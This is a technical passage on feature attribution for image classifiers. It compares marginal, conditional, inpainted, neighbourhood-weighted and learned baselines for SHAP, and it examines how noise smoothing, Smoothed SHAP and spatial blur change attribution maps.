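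Looking up the rows that match the remaining values works for a small table of yes-or-no answers but not for photographs, because a few exact pixel values are usually enough to single out one picture. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the extreme case, in which every feature value of an example is unique in the training data. The first feature added then identifies the example and receives the whole difference in score. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same share, whatever the model does. A usable method therefore has to learn from similar images what the missing pixels might be, and Frye and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

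The first is a generative model of the missing pixels. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers (16 for MNIST), and a decoder, which turns such a list back into an image. Frye and colleagues add a second encoder that receives only the kept pixels, and train it to approximate the distribution of lists that the first encoder produces from the whole image. To estimate $v(S)$, they draw lists from the second encoder, decode them into images, run the classifier on these images and average the scores.

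The second way skips the images. One trains a new network $g$ to predict the classifier's score for the whole image from the kept pixels alone, by minimising the average of

$$\bigl(f(x)-g(x_S)\bigr)^2$$

over many images and subsets. The best guess under squared error is the mean, so an ideal $g$ equals the conditional expectation. The network $g$ serves only one classifier and needs retraining for the next, whereas the generative model works for any classifier of the same data. But direct prediction needed roughly ten times fewer model evaluations for the same precision.

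Frye and colleagues tested both on black-and-white MNIST digits, with a simple network that classified 98% of the test digits correctly. The mean squared error between each value function and the score for the complete image was 0.0448 for marginal replacement, 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0121 for direct prediction. The error can't reach zero, because part of a digit doesn't determine the score of the whole. On a small table of survey answers about drug use, they could calculate the lowest achievable error, which was 0.0436. Direct prediction reached 0.0441.

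These errors show that the second method estimates the conditional expectation well, but not that marginal replacement gives worse explanations. The conditional expectation minimises this error by definition, so marginal replacement, which estimates a different quantity, was bound to have a higher error.

Frye and colleagues judged the maps by eye. For randomly selected digits, the handwritten strokes stood out with conditional replacement, whereas marginal replacement gave fainter values spread over the whole digit area. They also plotted how much a pixel changes the score on average, according to how many other pixels are already visible. With marginal replacement, most of the change came when nearly the whole digit was visible, while conditional replacement needed far fewer visible pixels. This is consistent with the criticism of composite images, since a network that can't interpret a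 composite will respond to a pixel only when few replaced pixels remain.

### Inpainting

An inpainter is the obvious tool for large colour photographs. Agarwal and Nguyen built one called DeepFill into three explanation methods, none of which is SHAP. The first slides a patch over the picture and records how the score changes. The second, LIME, is related to Kernel SHAP. It removes random groups of regions and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. The third searches for the smallest mask that destroys the classification.

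They first tested how well each filler removes an object. They filled in the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and ran a classifier that had recognised 92.3% of the originals. It still recognised 26.4% of the birds after blurring, 13.3% after greying out and 8.9% after inpainting. With random noise it recognised 4.4%, although the result looks nothing like a photograph. So a filler need not be realistic to hide an object, though noise may also have lowered the figure by disrupting the classifier in general.

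Agarwal and Nguyen then compared the maps on ImageNet using localisation error and a deletion score, both of which are better when lower. The localisation error is the percentage of images in which a box around the map's strongest area fails to match a box that a person drew around the object. The deletion score is an area under the curve, as before, with the removed pixels set to zero.

| Method | Localisation error, original filler | Localisation error, inpainting | Deletion score, original filler | Deletion score, inpainting |
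|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.1996 | 0.1769 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| Smallest mask | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.1530 | 0.1311 |

Inpainting improved every figure, though the gain in localisation for the smallest mask was tiny. The paper's text names the smallest mask with inpainting as the best method on the deletion test, but LIME with inpainting scored better in the paper's figures. The deletion scores are better evidence here than localisation, which only measures whether a map falls on the object, and a map that does so is wrong if the network relies on the scenery. The deletion test also replaced pixels with zeros, which should, if anything, have favoured the two methods that normally use a grey filler.

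Inpainting also made LIME's maps more similar across five random seeds, but plain LIME was often more consistent on images of birds and medium-sized objects.

Inpainters are harder to use for SHAP. Each subset size carries the same total weight in the Shapley formula, so half of the average comes from images with less than half of the pixels visible. Agarwal and Nguyen found that DeepFill does badly at this sort of task. When they kept only the bird and used DeepFill to fill in the surroundings, it put feathers and beaks in the background. DeepFill also returns one completed image, whereas conditional replacement requires an average over all the probable ones. It took 0.2 seconds to fill a 512-by-512 image on one graphics card. At that speed, a single filling for each of the 102,400 subsets that Kernel SHAP draws by default for a 224-by-224 photograph would take almost six hours.

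### Credit for a pixel that the model ignores

Even perfect conditional replacement can assign credit to a pixel that the model ignores, which many people find unacceptable. Suppose only two images exist, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and they are equally common. The model is $f=x_2$, so it ignores pixel 1. The image being explained is $(0,1)$, which has a score of 1.

| Pixels kept from the image | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
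|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pixel 1 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| pixel 2 only | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the second row. Marginal replacement keeps the black pixel 1 and draws pixel 2 from either image, so the score is 1 half the time. Conditional replacement draws pixel 2 only from the image in which pixel 1 is black. Pixel 2 is white in that image, so the score is always 1.

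With marginal replacement, pixel 1 adds nothing in either order and pixel 2 always adds 0.5, so the map is $(0,0.5)$. With conditional replacement, whichever pixel comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the map is $(0.25,0.25)$, which gives half of the credit to pixel 1 even though the model never uses it.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a real model. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements, and it used only three. Conditional replacement still gave non-zero shares to the other seven. They point out that in a fairness audit, someone who has deliberately kept a sensitive feature out of a model might see it receive a large share and conclude that the model uses it.

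In photographs the effect could be hard to notice. If a network recognises horses by the head alone, conditional replacement also gives credit to the legs, because legs of a certain shape make a horse's head probable. The map then shows a tidy outline of the whole animal, which a reader would probably find more convincing than a faithful map of the head. The clear strokes in the digit maps of Frye and colleagues may likewise include pixels the classifier doesn't use, because one part of a stroke predicts the rest.

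### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute between marginal and conditional replacement is about what an explanation is for. Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum as defenders of marginal replacement, who argue that conditional replacement confuses association with causation. They also cite Aas, Jullum and Løland, who object that marginal replacement runs the model on inputs that never occur and gives implausibly large shares of the attribution to highly correlated features.

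Frye and colleagues have a good reply to the ignored-pixel objection, which the two-pixel world can illustrate. A second model, $g=1-x_1$, ignores pixel 2 but gives the same scores as $f$ on the only two images that exist. Marginal replacement nevertheless gives attributions of $(0.5,0)$ for $g$ and $(0,0.5)$ for $f$. The difference comes entirely from the composites $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which neither model will ever have to classify. Conditional replacement gives $(0.25,0.25)$ for both models.

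They use census data to show why this could matter. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the person's sex. The altered network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the people. The share for sex fell to zero with marginal replacement but hardly changed with conditional replacement, because the network could still infer sex from the other features and its predictions were nearly the same.

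Defenders of marginal replacement can answer that zero is correct because the altered network does not respond to that entry in the table. They can add that fairness should be tested by comparing the network's decisions for men and women, not by using a feature attribution. They can also defend the composites as experiments, since changing one input while holding the others fixed is the usual way to find out what a program computes, and the result can be informative even if the combination is rare.

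This defence is weaker for neural networks than for simple formulas. Frye and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with 20 features. In 1% of the points, the first five features broke the usual pattern, which made those points outliers. The detector found every outlier. An explanation counted as correct if those five features received the five largest shares. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The composites created by marginal replacement also broke the usual pattern, so the detector reacted to them as outliers. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

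However, an outlier detector is about the worst model for marginal replacement, because it is designed to react to unusual combinations of features. Image classifiers have a different purpose, and how strongly they react to composites probably varies between networks.

Replacement that is true to the data can also hide differences between classifiers. Frye and colleagues show that if a classifier's probabilities are exactly right, conditional replacement yields the probability of the class given the kept pixels. That probability is a property of the photographs, so every perfect classifier gets the same map. A biologist can use such a map to see which markings distinguish two species, but an engineer can't use it to find out which of those markings a particular network uses.

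*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on why the features are correlated. For linear models with two features, its values equal the marginal ones if the features share a common cause, and the conditional ones if they influence each other. Neighbouring pixels are correlated because they show the same object in the same light, and changing one does not change the other. This reasoning favours marginal replacement for pixels, although image classifiers are not linear and the problem of composites remains.

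*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between marginal and conditional expectations should depend on the application. In the two-pixel world, the marginal map shows which pixel the program reads, and the conditional map shows which pixels carry information about the score. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing and adds that conditional expectations are difficult to estimate.

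### Neighbourhood SHAP

A compromise is to keep marginal replacement but draw mainly on background images that resemble the one being explained. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, call this Neighbourhood SHAP. It gives each background image $b$ a weight that falls with distance:

$$d_S(b)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_{\bar S}-b_{\bar S}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

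The distance covers only the removed pixels, $\bar S$, so the weights change from subset to subset. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly they fall. The value function is then a weighted average of the scores:

$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_b d_S(b)\,f(x_S,b_{\bar S})}{\sum_b d_S(b)}.$$

Changing the bandwidth requires no new runs of the classifier, because only the weights on the composites change. The estimate approaches the right value as the background grows, but with a narrow bandwidth it may depend on a handful of images and vary a lot. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest choosing a bandwidth that gives the nearest quarter of the background images at most three-quarters of the weight.

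As the bandwidth goes to infinity, all the weights become equal and the result is ordinary SHAP with marginal replacement. As it goes to zero, the replacements become indistinguishable from the original pixels, so removing a pixel changes nothing and every share goes to zero. (This assumes that the background contains images arbitrarily close to $x$. With a finite background that does not include $x$ itself, the weight ends up on the nearest image instead, and the shares need not vanish.)

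The shares add up to the image's score minus the weighted average score of its neighbours, rather than the average score of the whole background. If a picture of an 8 scores 0.9, the background averages 0.5 and the neighbours average 0.8, the total falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling both maps before comparing them.

The sign of a share can change as well. In their data on bicycle hire, ordinary SHAP gave a high temperature a positive share on a hot day, because people hire more bicycles in warm weather. The share was negative when the day was compared with similarly hot days, because a little more heat on a hot day tends to go with fewer hires.

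Neighbourhood SHAP does not entirely escape the ignored-pixel objection. In the world of two images, with $f=x_2$ and the image $(0,1)$, the formula above gives these shares:

| Bandwidth | Pixel 1 (ignored) | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel 1 gets a nonzero share even though the model does not use it, because it affects the distance used to weight the background images. While pixel 1 is missing, it counts towards the distance and increases the weight of the more similar background image. Once it is visible, it no longer counts, so the other image gains weight and the average score falls. Measuring the distance over the whole image for every subset would keep the weights constant and make the share of pixel 1 exactly zero.

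Ghalebikesabi and colleagues applied the idea to images, using Deep SHAP on MNIST. They trained a convolutional network and explained digits it classified as 8, with 100 images of 3s and 8s as the background. Ordinary Deep SHAP gave blurry maps, but with neighbourhood weights the largest values lay close to the strokes.

To check whether the sharper maps were also more accurate, they took the pixels that counted against an 8, set them to zero and measured how far the log-odds of a 3 moved. The change was larger for the neighbourhood version, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the experiment shows that nearby replacements make the maps sharper, and leaves open whether they make them more faithful. (Smoothed SHAP, from the same paper, averages the maps of neighbouring images and is a different method.)

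Nearby replacements are harder to choose for larger pictures because distance becomes a less reliable guide to similarity. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues warn that Euclidean distance can mislead when there are many features, and on tabular data they found that the benefit of nearby replacements shrank as the number of features grew. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a 224 by 224 colour photograph has over 150,000 values. By Euclidean distance, a photograph of a horse in a green field may well be closer to one of a tractor in a green field than to one of a horse on a beach.

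### Learned baselines

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, reject the idea that a replacement should look realistic. They return to a single baseline but learn it from the network, aiming for the one that makes the network's behaviour as simple as possible to describe.

They describe it by splitting the score into contributions from groups of pixels that act together. The contribution of a group $S$ is

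$$I_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),$$

which is what the whole group adds beyond the contributions of all its smaller subgroups. The Shapley value divides each $I_S$ equally among the pixels in the group. A bird's forehead, eyes and beak might count only when all three are visible. If the baseline merely blurs the forehead, some of that effect remains when the forehead is supposedly absent, and the calculation wrongly records it as a separate contribution of the eyes and beak.

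Ren and colleagues therefore define the best baseline as the one for which the fewest groups of pixels contribute noticeably. An image has too many groups to enumerate, so in practice they penalise the effects that appear when only a few pixels are visible.

The edge detector $f=(1-x_1)\cdot x_2$, applied to the image $(0,1)$, illustrates the penalty. The only contribution comes from pixel 2 alone with a black baseline, from pixel 1 alone with a white baseline, and from both pixels together with the baseline $(1,0)$. All three baselines therefore tie on the number of contributing groups. Penalising small groups selects $(1,0)$, and the map becomes $(0.5,0.5)$, which assigns credit to both pixels on which the score depends.

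Ren and colleagues compared fillers by measuring how much of this group structure remained or newly appeared after masking, relative to the original image, with an allowance for what pure noise produces. A lower value indicates a better filler.

| Data | Zero | Mean | Blur | Conditional | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.174 | 0.304 | 0.416 | 0.378 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.729 | 0.403 | 0.121 |

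The learned baseline does better on both image collections, but the comparison used only 20 images from each, and the measure is close to what the method was optimising. A separate test used a decision tree for MNIST whose structure provided reference values. Shapley values from the learned baseline were correct for 96.84% of the inputs, compared with 93.37% for SHAP's usual setting and 92.99% for a zero baseline. The gain is modest, and it depends on accepting the simplest description as the true one.

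A learned baseline is a single image, so a pixel that matches it gets zero attribution, as with any other baseline. It also takes a lot of computation to produce.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce much more convincing fillings than the inpainters of 2019. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses one such model, Stable Diffusion, to replace the pixels that a map ranks highest. It does this to test finished maps rather than to compute SHAP values, but the difficulties it reports are directly relevant to SHAP. The model fills in single pixels poorly when they are far apart, so the researchers replace patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They replace at most half of the image, because beyond that the model often just adds another object of the requested class.

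Pixel-level SHAP causes problems both because its random subsets consist of scattered single pixels and because half of the weight goes to images with more than half of the pixels missing. Using regions instead of single pixels would solve the first problem but not the second.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) combines image diffusion with a Shapley-type calculation for classifiers that take an image and a text together. Its players are the whole image and the whole text, so there are only four subsets to evaluate. It shows that the combination is workable with two players, far fewer than the 50,176 needed when each pixel is a player.

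### What would settle the dispute

Experiments can test the factual claim each side makes about image classifiers, but they can't decide whether a reader should care about the network or the photographs.

Critics of marginal replacement claim that its composite images distort the attribution maps. One could test this by training two networks that agree on nearly all real photographs, with composites added to the training set of only one. If their marginal maps differ a lot, one could then photograph scenes with and without a particular object and record how each network's score changes. If both scores change in the same way but the maps disagree about the object, the composites caused the disagreement.

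Critics of conditional replacement say that it credits pixels the network ignores. One could test this by building a classifier that can't use part of the image, for example by cropping its input, and measuring how much of the attribution falls in the part cropped out. The images should come from a program that can generate every possible completion with the right probability, so that any misplaced credit can be traced to conditional replacement itself and not to a poor inpainter. If the cropped-out part received only a few per cent of the total, engineers could use conditional maps with little risk. If it received a third, they would be mistaking patterns in the images for the behaviour of the network.

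## Smoothing by added noise, averaging and blurring

Pixel maps of photographs often look speckled, with high and low shares side by side in a patch of fur or grass that looks uniform. A better background does not necessarily fix this, so many people smooth their maps. Noise smoothing adds random noise to copies of the image and averages their maps. Smoothed SHAP averages the maps of similar images. Spatial blur averages a single map over neighbouring pixels.

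The speckle can have two causes. Part of it may be sampling error, the difference between a map computed from a limited number of random draws and the exact map that unlimited draws would give. Quadrupling the number of draws halves this error. But the exact map may also be speckled because of how the classifier works, and more draws won't remove that speckle. Rerunning the method with a new random seed distinguishes the two, because only the sampling error changes. Smoothing that removes speckle from the exact map changes the quantity the map shows.

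### The case for a local average

*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced noise smoothing for the plain gradient, the slope of the score at the image itself. This slope may fluctuate sharply with changes to the image too small to see, because it can jump whenever a unit in the network switches on or off. *SmoothGrad* calls the gradient at one point "less meaningful than a local average", as quoted by DEEL, a research group whose software includes the method.

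A classifier with one pixel shows why this is plausible. Let the score be

$$f(x)=x+0.01\,\sin(1000x).$$

The score never differs from the pixel's brightness by more than 0.01, but its slope at brightness $x$ is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, which swings from 11 to −9 over a brightness change of about 0.003. That change is less than 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one such step gives a value within 0.005 of 1 everywhere, which describes the classifier far better than 11 or −9.

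The example supports using noise of about one brightness step, which is too small to see. In practice, people often use 10–20% of the brightness range, or 25 to 50 steps, which makes the picture visibly grainy. Averaging over noise that large may remove fluctuations that matter.

The argument is also weaker for expected gradients than for the plain gradient, because expected gradients already averages slopes along the path from the background to the image. With a black baseline and no added noise, the exact share of a white pixel in the example is 1.008. A finite run is much less accurate. Each draw measures one slope between −9 and 11, so the standard deviation is still 0.5 after 200 draws. Adding noise of one brightness step leaves the standard deviation at about 0.5, because each draw still measures only one slope.

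### Infidelity

Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the image. Treat $\phi_i$ as the predicted change in the score per unit of brightness at pixel $i$, and let $I$ be a random change that one subtracts from the image. The infidelity is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i I_i\,\phi_i-\bigl(f(x)-f(x-I)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

and lower is better. (A SHAP share already includes the change in brightness, so with a single baseline one would first divide it by $x_i-b_i$.)

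The true change in the score depends on the slopes between $x-I$ and $x$, so the map with the lowest infidelity is a weighted average of slopes over the region that the changes cover. The slope at $x$ alone usually has higher infidelity. If we darken the pixel of the one-pixel classifier by 0.1 at a point where the slope is 11, the score falls by between 0.08 and 0.12. The slope at that point predicts a fall of 1.1, a squared error of about 1, while the smoothed slope predicts 0.1, a squared error of at most 0.0004. But if we darken the pixel by only 0.0001, the unsmoothed slope makes the better prediction. Whether smoothing reduces infidelity therefore depends on the size of the changes in the test.

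Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Expected Grad-CAM* that combining kernel smoothing with expected gradients reduces infidelity. Their method produces class activation maps, not SHAP pixel maps. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image a visual pattern occurs. Expected Grad-CAM changes only how the standard method, Grad-CAM, weights these grids. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient, then adds the grids up and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

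On ImageNet photographs and VGG16, a network from 2014, Buono and colleagues' method had an infidelity of 4.99, compared with 8.12 for Grad-CAM. This comparison does not isolate smoothing, because the method also introduces a background. Smooth Grad-CAM++ is a closer test of noise alone, and it scored 7.50, compared with 7.98 for the same method without noise. HiRes-CAM, which adds no noise, scored 5.73. Smoothing therefore probably accounts for only part of the improvement, and it is unclear how much would carry over to SHAP. Buono and colleagues also acknowledge that making a map less sensitive so that it is easier to read can worsen its scores on current measures of faithfulness.

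### Noise smoothing in SHAP and Captum

The SHAP library offers noise smoothing in GradientExplainer, its implementation of expected gradients. SHAP's tutorial *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* states that this smoothing can produce smoother attributions that "better capture correlated regions of the image". The tutorial illustrates this with two photographs but does not test it. It computes attributions for the inputs to the network's seventh layer, not for the pixels, so the noise is added to those inputs.

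Noise smoothing does not by itself link neighbouring pixels, because the noise at each pixel is independent of the noise at its neighbours and the calculation ignores where pixels are. Shuffling the pixels of every image and rewiring the network to match would produce the same map, with its pixels shuffled in the same way. Noise smoothing can still bring out a region whose pixels already affect the score in similar ways.

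Expected gradients multiplies each slope by the difference between the image and a background image. With noise $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, this difference could use either the noisy image or the clean one. The noisy version is

$$\phi_i^{\sigma}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{b,\alpha,\varepsilon}\!\left[(x_i+\varepsilon_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x+\varepsilon-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

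The clean version has $(x_i-b_i)$ in front and is otherwise the same. *背景知识* ("Background knowledge"), a Chinese blog post, reproduces the TensorFlow code of GradientExplainer. In simplified form, each draw runs as follows:

```
x_noisy = x + sigma * gaussian_noise
point   = t * x_noisy + (1 - t) * b
delta   = x_noisy - b
share   = delta * gradient_at(point)
```

The difference `delta` uses the noisy image. GradientShap, the version of expected gradients in Captum, a PyTorch library of explanation methods, also adds the noise first and then subtracts the background image from the noisy copy.

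The choice affects the result even with unlimited draws. The table gives the exact attribution of one pixel with brightness 1, a baseline of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Score | No noise | Noisy difference | Clean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| $x^3$ | 1 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

For $x^2$, the slope at the random point is $2\alpha(1+\varepsilon)$, and $2\alpha$ averages 1. With the noisy difference, the attribution is the average of $(1+\varepsilon)^2$, which is $1+\sigma^2=1.25$. With the clean difference, it is the average of $1+\varepsilon$, which is 1. The last row shows that the clean difference does not always preserve the correct total.

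Adding noise does not change the expected map for a linear model, because the noise averages out. The expected map also stays the same for the two-pixel edge detector $f=(1-x_1)\cdot x_2$, because that score is linear in each pixel separately. With a black baseline, the expected map of the image $(0,1)$ is still $(0,1)$, so the black pixel still gets zero attribution after smoothing.

The noisy difference has a simple interpretation. The smoothed map is the average of the ordinary expected-gradients maps of all the noisy copies:

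$$\phi^{\sigma}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\bigl[\phi(x+\varepsilon)\bigr].$$

The smoothed shares add up to the average score of the noisy copies minus the average score of the background. Suppose a network scores a photograph 0.9, its noisy copies 0.6 on average and the background 0.1 on average. The smoothed shares then add up to 0.5, whereas the photograph's own shares add up to 0.8.

Captum can return a "convergence delta", which measures how far the sum of the shares is from the total that completeness requires, but it calculates this from the noisy copies. In the $x^2$ example, the delta averages zero even though the expected attribution is 1.25 and the clean image's score difference is 1. A small delta is therefore no evidence that the shares add up correctly for the original image.

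Noise smoothing often increases sampling error. With a single baseline and a linear score of slope 1, every draw gives the same answer without noise, so the sampling error is zero. With noise of 0.15, the standard deviation of the share is about 0.067 after 5 draws and about 0.011 after 200. In the $x^2$ example, noise of 0.5 raises the standard deviation after 200 draws from 0.04 to 0.10. Noise could reduce sampling error for a network whose slopes are gentler on noisy images, but this is not guaranteed. More draws reduce sampling error with or without noise.

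The noisy copies may also be out of distribution. Gaussian noise pushes a pure white or black pixel outside the valid range in half of the copies, and neither library clips these values. But clipping noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 would brighten black pixels by 0.06 on average, which would change the map even for a linear model.

Captum's GradientShap, like SHAP, adds no noise by default, even though its description mentions adding white noise. It also defaults to only 5 draws, so the default settings give a rough estimate of expected gradients with no smoothing. NoiseTunnel, Captum's general tool for noise smoothing, has a default standard deviation of 1.0, which is the full range from black to white if brightness runs from 0 to 1. It can also return the average of the squared maps or the variance of the maps, but neither preserves the signs of the shares or their total.

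Anyone publishing a noise-smoothed map should state the standard deviation of the noise and the brightness scale, since 0.15 is heavy noise on a scale from 0 to 1 and almost none on a scale from 0 to 255. Readers also need the number of draws, the software version, whether the difference was computed from the noisy or the clean image, and the average score of the noisy copies. Comparing the map with an unsmoothed one computed with the same number of draws shows what the noise changed.

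According to the SHAP documentation, one seed in GradientExplainer controls both the noise and the other random draws. Another setting returns variances along with the shares, which helps show how much sampling error remains. Captum generates the noise with PyTorch but picks the points on the path with NumPy, so a repeatable run requires seeding both. According to a comment in Captum's code, the noise is hard to make deterministic and this needs investigation.

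### Smoothed SHAP

Smoothed SHAP, which Ghalebikesabi and colleagues proposed alongside Neighbourhood SHAP, uses real images instead of noisy copies. One computes an ordinary SHAP map for each image $x_k$ in a collection and then takes a weighted average:

$$\phi_i^{\text{smooth}}(x)=\frac{\sum_k d(x_k,x)\,\phi_i(x_k)}{\sum_k d(x_k,x)},\qquad d(x_k,x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_k\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

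The bandwidth $\sigma$ works as in Neighbourhood SHAP, but the distance is measured over the whole image. If the maps already exist, smoothing them takes very little computation.

Smoothed SHAP's shares add up to the neighbours' weighted average score minus the background's average score. In the earlier example of a picture of an 8, Neighbourhood SHAP divided up only 0.1 of ordinary SHAP's total of 0.4. Smoothed SHAP divides up the remaining 0.3.

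This can be the right quantity if the input is uncertain. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give the example of a person's weight, which varies during the day and may be measured wrongly. An explanation for a range of weights may then be more useful than one for a single reading. They tested the idea on tabular data, not images. In a model of bicycle hire with noise added to the humidity readings, smoothing reduced the mean squared error of the shares from 195.0 to 190.7. In a model of income that used age groups instead of exact ages, the error fell from 0.0037 to 0.0030. The closest equivalent for images would be a grainy photograph, but averaging the maps of other photographs is an indirect way to allow for grain.

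Smoothing can also reverse the signs of an individual's SHAP attributions. For a 42-year-old man in the income data, ordinary SHAP gave age a positive attribution and education a negative one. Smoothing with a bandwidth above 1 reversed both signs. The smoothed attributions describe people like him and would be misleading as an explanation of his own prediction.

#### The bound on how fast the map can change

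Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give a bound on how much the smoothed map can vary between images. If the score is bounded, there is a constant $L$ such that

$$\bigl|\phi_i^{\text{smooth}}(x)-\phi_i^{\text{smooth}}(y)\bigr|\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for nearby images $x$ and $y$, and the upper limit on $L$ falls as the bandwidth grows. Such an $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, the most that a share can change per unit of distance.

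Their proof applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, where it can fail. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from end to end is 4, but the squares of the two steps add up to only 2. The conclusion survives, because one can differentiate the weighted average directly. Its slope is $2/\sigma^2$ times the weighted covariance between the shares and the images. Let $R$ be the difference between the largest and smallest share of pixel $i$ in the collection, and $D$ the largest distance between two of its images. The covariance in any direction is at most $(R/2)(D/2)$, so

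$$L\le\frac{RD}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Doubling the bandwidth therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. If a pixel's shares range from 0 to 0.4 and the images are at most 10 units apart, a bandwidth of 10 gives a bound of 0.02 per unit of distance, and a bandwidth of 20 gives 0.005. On MNIST, smoothing also lowered the measured Lipschitz constants, even when it was too slight to change the maps visibly.

The derivation would work for any numbers in place of the SHAP shares, including shares from a different network. The bound therefore guarantees a kind of stability but not faithfulness.

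As the bandwidth goes to infinity, all the weights become equal and every image gets the same global map, the plain average over the collection. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues note that people often use this average as a global explanation, but it can be useless for signed pixel shares. Swapping the image and the baseline reverses the sign of every Shapley share, because it reverses the process of uncovering one image over the other. In the two-pixel example, $(0,0)$ has the map $(0.5,-0.5)$ against the baseline $(1,1)$, and $(1,1)$ has the map $(-0.5,0.5)$ against the baseline $(0,0)$. If the same collection also serves as the background, all the shares cancel in pairs and the global map is zero everywhere.

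The average map may not be blank if the collection and the background differ. For example, averaging the maps of many 8s against a background of 3s could show where the two digits usually differ. But every image would get the same map, including an 8 that the network recognised for an unusual reason.

#### Sampling error and bias

Smoothed SHAP reduces sampling error. If the maps of 25 neighbours have equal weight and similar, independent errors, their average has a fifth of the error of a single map. However, taking 25 times as many draws for the original image would reduce its error by the same factor, for about the same computation and without bringing in other images. Smoothing therefore saves computation only if one needs the neighbours' maps anyway.

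It also changes the quantity, even for a linear model. Suppose the score is the brightness of one pixel, standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across a large collection. If the pixel has the value 2 in some image, its ordinary share is 2. With a bandwidth of 1, its smoothed share is 1.33, because more of the image's neighbours have pixel values below 2 than above it. Symmetric noise would have left the expected share at 2.

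Ghalebikesabi and colleagues approximate this bias for small bandwidths. It grows with the bandwidth and with the curvature of the SHAP values, meaning how unevenly a pixel's share changes as the image changes. They warn that a larger bandwidth makes the result less representative of the model's behaviour at the image itself. Their formula for the variance divides by the number of images times the product of the bandwidths, one for each feature. With narrow bandwidths and hundreds of pixels, the product of the bandwidths is so small that no realistic number of images could keep the variance low. A wider bandwidth reduces the variance but increases the bias.

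Averaging attribution maps across photographs raises a further difficulty, because it combines the attributions at the same position in each image. MNIST digits are centred and roughly the same size, so strokes in different images usually fall near one another. If a horse stands on the left in one photograph and on the right in another, the average map may show two faint horses, although each photograph contains only one.

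A published map should come with the bandwidth, the distance measure, the source and number of the images, the neighbours' average score and, ideally, the largest weight. If one image has a weight of 0.95, the map involves hardly any averaging, and readers should know whether that image is the original. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the values over a range of bandwidths, which would reveal sign changes like the one for the 42-year-old.

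### Spatial blur

Spatial blur works on a finished map and does not use the classifier at all. Each pixel's new value is a weighted average of its own share and those of its neighbours. With weights $(1/4,1/2,1/4)$, a row of three pixels with shares $(0,4,0)$ becomes

$$(1,2,1).$$

The total is still 4, so the blurred map still satisfies completeness. But if the outer pixels had no effect on the score, the map violates the dummy condition, because together they get half of the credit instead of zero.

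Blurring can also remove credit that belongs in the map. If shares alternate between 4 and −4 along a row, each pixel away from the ends becomes $\tfrac12\cdot4-\tfrac14\cdot4-\tfrac14\cdot4=0$, or the same sum with signs reversed. A classifier that responds to fine stripes could produce such a pattern, and the blurred map would be blank where the score depends on the pixels most. Taking absolute values after blurring would leave those pixels at 0, but taking them before blurring would make every pixel in the row 4, and blurring would not change that.

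Blurring is guaranteed to preserve the total attribution only away from the border. If the software treats pixels beyond the edge as zero, $(4,0,0)$ becomes $(2,1,0)$ and a quarter of the attribution is lost. Repeating the edge pixel beyond the border gives $(3,1,0)$, which keeps the total.

Blurring reduces sampling error. If the errors at neighbouring pixels are independent and equally large, these weights reduce the standard deviation to 61% of its original value when applied along rows, and to 37.5% when applied along both rows and columns. Matching the second reduction without blurring would require about seven times as many draws, or about 1,400 instead of GradientExplainer's default of 200. For a single photograph, that may take only seconds or minutes, and the extra draws would leave the exact map unchanged. Blurring is a more reasonable shortcut for thousands of images, if readers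 only need to know roughly where the attribution lies.

A blurred map should come with the blur's weights or its width in pixels, how the border was handled, and whether absolute values were taken before or after blurring. Enlarging a coarse map by interpolation spreads attribution across neighboring pixels in much the same way, so a map computed on a 14-by-14 grid needs to be labeled as such even if it is displayed as a smooth 224-by-224 image.

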